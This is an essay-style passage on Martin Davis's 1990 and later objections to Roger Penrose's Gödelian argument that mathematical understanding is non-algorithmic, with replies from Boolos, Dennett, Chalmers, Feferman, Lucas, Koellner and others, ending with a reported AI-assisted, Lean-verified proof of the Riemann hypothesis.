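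Penrose also argued that the Gödelian insight depends on understanding that "for all" means "for all natural numbers", and that formal rules cannot fully capture this meaning. The earlier system with the extra object c illustrates the problem, because its axioms are consistent but do not describe the natural numbers correctly. However, this understanding does not especially help a person get from consistency to G(F). Both are statements that no natural number codes a certain kind of proof, so a person needs to understand "natural number" for the premise as much as for the conclusion.

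Penrose described Davis as a mathematician "of a formalist disposition" and wondered how such people could find proofs within F more acceptable than the argument for G(F). In a note, he joked that a committed formalist would accept G(F) only if it were false, because it would be a theorem of F only in that case.

Davis's commentary does not support this label. He called the Gödel sentence "true but unprovable", so he did not equate truth with provability in a given system. He was confident that the equation for Peano arithmetic has no solutions, although Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. He emphasized formal logic and proof checking, but he used them to explain why mathematicians agree about proofs. He also held that people accept new axioms on grounds similar to those for physical theories, which goes beyond following formal rules.

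Davis expressed similar views in his later writings. In *Am I a Platonist?*, Davis (2003) defended the objectivity of mathematics and said that mathematicians learn what is objectively true through hard work. One example was Evangelista Torricelli's 17th-century discovery that an infinitely long solid can have a finite volume. He also said that a proof of inconsistency could still refute axioms about very large infinite sets. In *Pragmatic platonism*, Davis (2018) argued that all mathematical knowledge is empirical to some extent.

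### The unknowable algorithm X

Another commentator objected that Penrose had shown only that people can outdo one particular algorithm. Penrose compared his reasoning to Euclid's proof that there is no greatest prime. For any prime n, n! + 1 has a prime factor larger than n, so n is not the greatest prime. He argued that people can similarly outdo any algorithm that someone proposes as the one they use.

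But Euclid's argument works for every prime, while people can use Gödel's only when they have reason to trust the algorithm. Penrose included this restriction in his own conclusion that people do not find mathematical truth by any "knowable algorithm".

That leaves the possibility that mathematicians use an algorithm, X, whose soundness they cannot know. Penrose called this "a more serious issue". He said he had never claimed that X was mathematically impossible, but he thought it "exceedingly unlikely". He repeated his book's argument that mathematics is built from simple and obvious ingredients, not from a horrendously complicated algorithm. He told Davis he meant that the ingredients are obvious, not that whole arguments always are.

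Davis's example of ZFC is a problem for this answer. The axioms of ZFC are fairly short, yet their consistency is not obvious, so an algorithm need not be very complicated for its soundness to be hard to establish. Penrose could reply that if X consisted of principles mathematicians already accept, they would trust X once they saw it. But if X were a description of how brains learn and reason, it might not contain anything they would recognize as an axiom.

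In the same issue, the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested how such an algorithm could have evolved. Chess programs win reliably, although they are not guaranteed to reach checkmate. Similarly, an algorithm that evolved to keep people alive might be very good at recognizing mathematical truths without being infallible. Penrose found it implausible that selection for tasks such as designing mammoth traps would produce an algorithm suited to abstract mathematics. He thought evolution had favoured a general ability to understand. But a general learning algorithm might help people design traps and prove theorems, so the evolutionary argument does not by itself show that understanding is non-algorithmic.

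Penrose also responded to the mistakes that Davis and others had mentioned, saying that the mathematical community makes "extraordinarily few" and that an algorithm produced by natural selection could not explain this. He later added that mathematical errors can in principle be corrected. Davis's examples partly support this, since other logicians found the contradictions in Frege's, Church's and Quine's systems, and parts of the work survived.

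However, a low error rate is not enough for the Gödel argument. If the principles that mathematicians accept contain even one contradiction, the corresponding formal system is inconsistent and its Gödel sentence is false, so anyone who claimed to see that it was true would be wrong. Penrose mentions that Turing, too, seems to have thought that human fallibility could explain how a brain that follows an algorithm can appreciate Gödel's theorem. Penrose doubts that inaccuracy could make a brain work better. But the fallibility objection does not require inaccuracy to improve the brain, because Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems.

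In 1996 Penrose considered an algorithm that generates exactly those truths of the form "every number has property Q" that people could in principle recognize. If such an algorithm exists, one can use it to construct an equation that has no solutions, although people could never prove that it has none. Penrose still found the algorithm far-fetched, but he granted that, when the question is put in terms of equations, its existence did "not seem at all out of the question".

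This concession supports Davis's claim that Gödel's theorem has "nothing decisive to contribute". Elsewhere in his 1990 reply, Penrose wrote that the theorem makes it possible to "demonstrate" that conscious understanding is non-algorithmic. But by his own account, the theorem leaves X possible, and his case against X depends on judgements about mathematical practice and evolution. The theorem still constrains the alternatives. If mathematicians follow a consistent algorithm that can reproduce Gödel's reasoning, they cannot use that algorithm to establish both which algorithm they follow and that it is consistent.

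## How did the dispute continue, and how did other readers judge it?

Davis's closest ally in the 1990 issue was George Boolos, a logician at MIT. Boolos granted, for the sake of argument, that people can see that the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic is true, because they can see that this system proves nothing false. But Peano arithmetic covers only a fragment of mathematics. Set theory covers almost all of it, and Boolos thought there is no sense of "see" in which anyone can see that set theory is consistent.

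Boolos told a true story about two distinguished set theorists, whom he called J and M. J sent M a purported proof that set theory becomes inconsistent if one adds the axiom that there is a measurable cardinal, a very large kind of infinite number. M, who was fond of the extended theory, went through the manuscript and found a mistake on about page 39. M may have expected to find one, but did not know until then that the proof was wrong. Boolos suggested that mathematicians might be in the same position with ordinary set theory as Frege was in May 1902, a month before Russell's letter reached him, and that someone might discover a million-page derivation of 0 = 1 two hundred years from now.

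Boolos also shared Davis's view that when mathematicians quickly agree on a new proof, this shows only that they see that the theorem follows from the mathematics they already accept.

Boolos asked whether people *know* that set theory is consistent. A defender of Penrose could reply that this standard is too high, since few beliefs would meet it. That reply works less well against Davis, who agreed that most mathematicians accept the consistency of ZFC but argued that they came to accept it slowly, through experience. That would be true even if no contradiction ever turned up.

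### Other objections from 1990

Dennett was willing to grant that no algorithm is guaranteed to recognise mathematical truth, but he rejected the inference that no algorithm can explain why mathematicians are so good at recognising it. His chess programs are a counterexample. An algorithm might succeed 999 times out of 1,000 even though nobody could prove that it would. This objection does not depend on doubts about set theory.

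Davis's list of great logicians whose systems were inconsistent fits Dennett's account, which predicts that experts will make this kind of mistake. Unlike Davis, Dennett offered an explanation of how an algorithmic brain could do mathematics. He also noted that Penrose could not prove that an ideal community of mathematicians would always end up with consistent beliefs, because the theorems Penrose relied on rule out such a proof by the community itself.

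Two philosophers attacked the later steps of Penrose's argument. Jeremy Butterfield accepted that an algorithm describing a mathematician might be too complex for anyone to check, but he denied that this conflicts with the demand that each step of a proof be simple and obvious. A written proof can consist of simple steps even if the brain process that produced it was extremely complicated.

David Chalmers questioned whether mathematicians share a single algorithm, since they disagree about the axiom of choice and even more about other axioms of set theory. If the shared algorithm is so vague, it has no definite Gödel sentence. This objection is weaker against what Penrose says about whole numbers, where Chalmers thought a shared algorithm was perhaps plausible. His other objection, which was close to Davis's, was that people accept Gödel sentences because they have a "built-in faith" that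 their mathematical systems are consistent, and a programmer could give a machine the same faith.

### The second round, 1993

In September 1993 the journal published a smaller round of commentary. Davis contributed "How Subtle Is Gödel's Theorem? More on Roger Penrose", and four others wrote short pieces. Penrose (1993) replied in the seven-page *An emperor still without mind*.

Later accounts of the debate say little about what Davis argued there. Feferman mentions his complaint about Penrose's "slapdash scholarship". De Mol and colleagues say Davis's two pieces reject Penrose's claims "with clear technical arguments", but quote only the first. These accounts do not show whether Davis added a new objection in 1993 or how Penrose answered him.

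Davis had already corrected some of Penrose's history in 1990. The *Entscheidungsproblem* is the problem of finding an algorithm that decides whether a formula follows from given premises. Penrose had written that Hilbert posed it at a congress in Bologna in 1928, but Davis pointed out that it came from Hilbert and Ackermann's textbook of that year. Penrose had also conflated this problem with Hilbert's tenth problem. Davis thought that later discoveries justified this "after the fact", because one can translate the question of whether a program stops into a question about an equation.

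Feferman thought Penrose's second book, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), had "lots more" of the same fault. For example, Penrose credited Rosser with Gödel's second theorem, and Feferman with a result that Turing had proved. Penrose admitted that searching the literature had never been one of his strengths. He said he usually took a few key points from other people's work and then thought alone, so he was most likely to go wrong when he relied on second-hand information. He asked readers to judge his main arguments on their merits, since he had worked those out himself.

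### The new argument in *Shadows of the Mind*

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, distinguished two arguments in the new book. The first starts from the conclusion that mathematicians do not use an algorithm they can know to be sound. Chalmers accepted this conclusion. If a sound system F captures human reasoning, F cannot prove its own consistency, so people should not expect to establish it either.

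Penrose then had to rule out an algorithm F that is sound but that people cannot know is sound. He argued that any such F would consist of axioms and rules of inference, and that people could see that each axiom is true and each rule valid, because they would not rely on rules they found "fundamentally dubious". They could therefore see that F is sound.

Chalmers objected that F might be a simulation of an entire brain, which takes in a statement, runs for a while and outputs "yes" or "no". Craig's lemma makes it possible to convert such a program into a system with axioms and rules, but the rules might be about as complicated as the original program, and in that case nobody could tell by inspection whether they were valid. This makes Davis's difficulty worse, because mathematicians needed decades to become confident even in ZFC, which logicians designed for people to read.

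The second argument avoids this problem because it does not require anyone to examine F. Here "I am F" means that F captures every method of mathematical proof that is in principle available to humans. In Penrose's own restatement, a mathematician reasons roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F. Human methods of proof are trustworthy, so F is sound.
2. Let F′ be F together with the statement "I am F". Adding a true statement to a sound system gives a sound system, so F′ is sound as well.
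3. The Gödel sentence G(F′) is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just derived G(F′) from the assumption that I am F, and F′ is supposed to contain everything that I can derive in this way.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Chalmers thought this argument was much better than the earlier ones and regretted that most reviewers had missed it. He considered its weak point to be the premise that people know with certainty that their own reasoning is sound. He built on a suggestion by Daryl McCullough to argue that this premise leads to a contradiction even without the assumption that reasoning is algorithmic.

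In this thought experiment, an ideal reasoner knows elementary arithmetic. Whenever she can assert something, she can also assert that she believes it, and she knows this about herself. She also knows that she believes whatever follows from her beliefs by simple logical steps. Gödel's method gives a sentence S equivalent to "she does not believe S".

If she believed S, she would believe both that she does not believe S and that she does, so her beliefs would be inconsistent. She can follow this reasoning herself, so she knows that if her beliefs are consistent, she does not believe S. If she is also certain that her beliefs are consistent, she concludes that she does not believe S. But this conclusion is equivalent to S, so she now believes S, and her beliefs are inconsistent.

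Chalmers concluded that people may be sound, but that they cannot know this with complete certainty.

Penrose replied that such trust in oneself is contradictory only if there is no limit on the kinds of statement involved. He gave the example of a system that makes assertions only about whether particular computations run for ever, and is always right. The system could also consider the fact that all its assertions are true. This would not lead to a contradiction, because the sentence corresponding to S is not about whether a particular computation runs for ever, so the system would never assert it. Penrose said his own argument needed only statements of this limited kind.

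His example shows that certainty about one's own soundness is not always contradictory. But the imagined system is not an algorithm, and the example gives no reason to think that people resemble it. Penrose's argument derives a contradiction from the assumptions that F captures human methods of proof and that people are certain those methods are sound. Penrose gave up the first assumption, but one could give up the second instead. He thought a mathematician was unlikely to do that, since the point of a proof is to make people believe its conclusion. But people can believe something firmly without being certain of it. Davis took this attitude even to Peano arithmetic when he wrote that he would not claim to *know* that a supposed proof of its inconsistency was wrong.

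Penrose still regarded the simpler Gödelian argument, not the new one, as his real reason for rejecting the computational view of the mind.

### Feferman on how people know that a system is consistent

Feferman found it extremely implausible that the mind is a computer, but he wrote that Penrose's use of Gödel's theorem did nothing to strengthen his opinion.

According to Feferman, Penrose assumed that people recognise a system as sound by understanding which objects it describes and seeing that its axioms are true of them. This works well enough for the natural numbers, but set theory assumes a definite totality of arbitrary sets of natural numbers, which Feferman considered highly problematic. Gödel himself had said in a 1933 lecture that the Platonism behind the axioms of set theory "cannot satisfy any critical mind" and does not even produce the conviction that they are consistent.

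Feferman described another way to gain confidence that a system is consistent. Logicians can sometimes prove that one system is consistent if another one is, which is useful when there are better reasons to trust the second system. They have also shown that relatively weak systems suffice for most everyday mathematics. All the mathematics used in science seems to fit into a system that logicians can prove is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. People can therefore have good reasons to accept many Gödel sentences without claiming any insight into a world of infinite sets.

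Davis had emphasised long experience with axioms, and Feferman emphasised proofs that connect one system to another. Neither kind of support requires the direct perception of truth that Penrose described.

### Lucas's defence

Lucas thought Penrose had been too polite to his critics. Penrose had said the misunderstandings were his own fault for not explaining things more clearly. In a 1996 talk, later published in *The Gödelian Argument* (Lucas 2003), Lucas called this "charitable and courteous" but "quite untrue". He thought most critics had not read either man's work carefully and were raising objections that both had already answered.

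He recalled that Hilary Putnam had raised the consistency objection in a bar in Princeton when Lucas first explained the argument to him. Lucas answered it by comparing the debate to two examinations. When the mechanist presents a machine as a model of Lucas's mind, Lucas first asks whether it is consistent. If the mechanist can't vouch for that, the machine fails the first examination, because an inconsistent machine would affirm everything, unlike a mind. If the mechanist does vouch for it, Lucas knows that the machine's Gödel sentence is true, but the machine cannot prove it and so fails the second.

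This answer somewhat challenges the mechanist, who needs a reason to think the model is good. But the mechanist might sincerely not know whether it is consistent. And if the mechanist vouches for its consistency, Lucas has received information that the machine lacks. Given the same information, a machine could also conclude that the Gödel sentence is true. Lucas would say that this is now a different machine, but his own knowledge has also changed since the conversation began.

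The computer scientist John McCarthy had made a similar point in a review of Penrose's first book. McCarthy (2006) recalled in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* that his review included an imaginary dialogue in which a program offers to use any formalization of arithmetic Penrose likes, as long as Penrose supplies "confidence in its consistency".

Davis questioned whether inconsistency is easy to notice. In *inconsistency*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Davis (2006) described trying to make a computer derive a contradiction from a system that Ernst Specker had proved inconsistent. The computer never found one. Even the shortest proof of a contradiction can be very long, so an inconsistent machine might behave sensibly for a long time. This is a serious problem for Lucas's first examination, which assumes that an inconsistent machine would look quite unlike a mind.

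The system was Quine's *New Foundations*, a version of set theory, with the axiom of choice added. Rosser was on Davis's 1990 list because he had based a textbook on *New Foundations* and included a chapter on the consequences of the axiom of choice. He was angry about being listed, with some reason. The charge against him was weaker than the one against Frege, because Specker refuted only the combination of *New Foundations* and the axiom of choice, while Frege's basic system was itself contradictory.

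Lucas also claimed that people can always go further than a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences. Continuing the process requires new names for larger and larger infinite ordinals, and no algorithm can supply all of them. He was confident that people could always invent another name "by the exercise of ingenuity". Chalmers had argued in 1990 that people are finite too, so they would also have to stop somewhere.

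### Later assessments by logicians

In *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, Raatikainen (2020) traces the main objection to Gödelian arguments, which Davis also made, to a 1960 paper by Putnam. He cites Davis's commentary for the more specific point that confidence in consistency is a matter of degree, and adds that intuition may be of no help at all for some complicated systems.

Raatikainen adds an argument that Davis did not give. It concerns statements of the form "every number has property Q", where an algorithm can check Q for each number. If such a statement is added as an axiom to a weak but sound system of arithmetic, the enlarged system is consistent exactly when the statement is true, because the original system can refute any false statement of this kind by calculation. A person who could always tell whether a system was consistent could therefore settle every such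 statement, including many on which the best mathematicians have made no progress.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, reaches a stronger conclusion. He sets up a formal theory of what an idealized human mind can prove, with assumptions generous to Penrose's side. The ideal mind knows every truth of logic, accepts whatever follows from what it knows, and proves only truths. If it knows something, it also knows that it knows it.

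The theory proves Gödel's 1951 claim that either no machine produces exactly the mathematical truths that the ideal mind can prove, or there are mathematical truths that this mind can never prove. It also proves that the mind cannot know of any particular machine that it has the same mathematical output as the mind. But William Reinhardt showed in 1985 that the theory is consistent with the existence of a machine with the same output. Timothy Carlson later showed that it is also consistent with the mind knowing that there is such a machine, as long as the mind does not know which one it is.

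Davis had identified a missing premise in Penrose's argument. Reinhardt's result means that no other argument from the same assumptions can refute the existence of such a machine either. Koellner applies this result to Lucas's argument and to Penrose's first book. The "I am F" argument needs a stronger theory of truth, which Koellner discusses in a second paper.

Koellner's example of a system whose consistency nobody could then determine was Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an extra axiom. This system is consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true. Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis in November 2026 that he had found with the company's AI model,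 Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Penrose had argued in *Shadows of the Mind* that a computer cannot even simulate the physical processes that produce awareness, so one would expect computers to also fall short in the outward signs of understanding. Their success in mathematics is evidence against that expectation. But it doesn't test his argument from Gödel's theorem, because the theorem doesn't prevent an algorithm from finding proofs that exist within a formal system.

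### The commentary's influence and Davis's later view

Davis's commentary has had modest influence. In November 2025 the citation index Crossref listed fifteen works that cite it, including six from the 1993 round and two by Davis. The index is incomplete, as it omits Raatikainen's 2020 paper.

Members of the mailing list discussed the list of logicians in 2003 under the title "Davis's honor Roll", as Raatikainen (2006) recalled in *Inconsistent systems*. He had repeated the list himself in a later discussion of Lucas and Penrose, adding the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf.

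Davis returned to Penrose in *Universality is Ubiquitous*, the slides for a lecture on Turing's universal machine. He divided what he called "the AI hypothesis" into the claims that the human mind is a function of the brain and that the brain is a computer. He thought that anyone who accepts both should find the aims of AI reasonable, and that anyone who thinks human-level AI is impossible should reject at least one of them. Penrose accepts the first and rejects the second. The second claim is partly about physics, and the AI researcher Thomas Breuel had pointed out in the 1990 issue that no known physical process could be used to build a device more powerful than a Turing machine.
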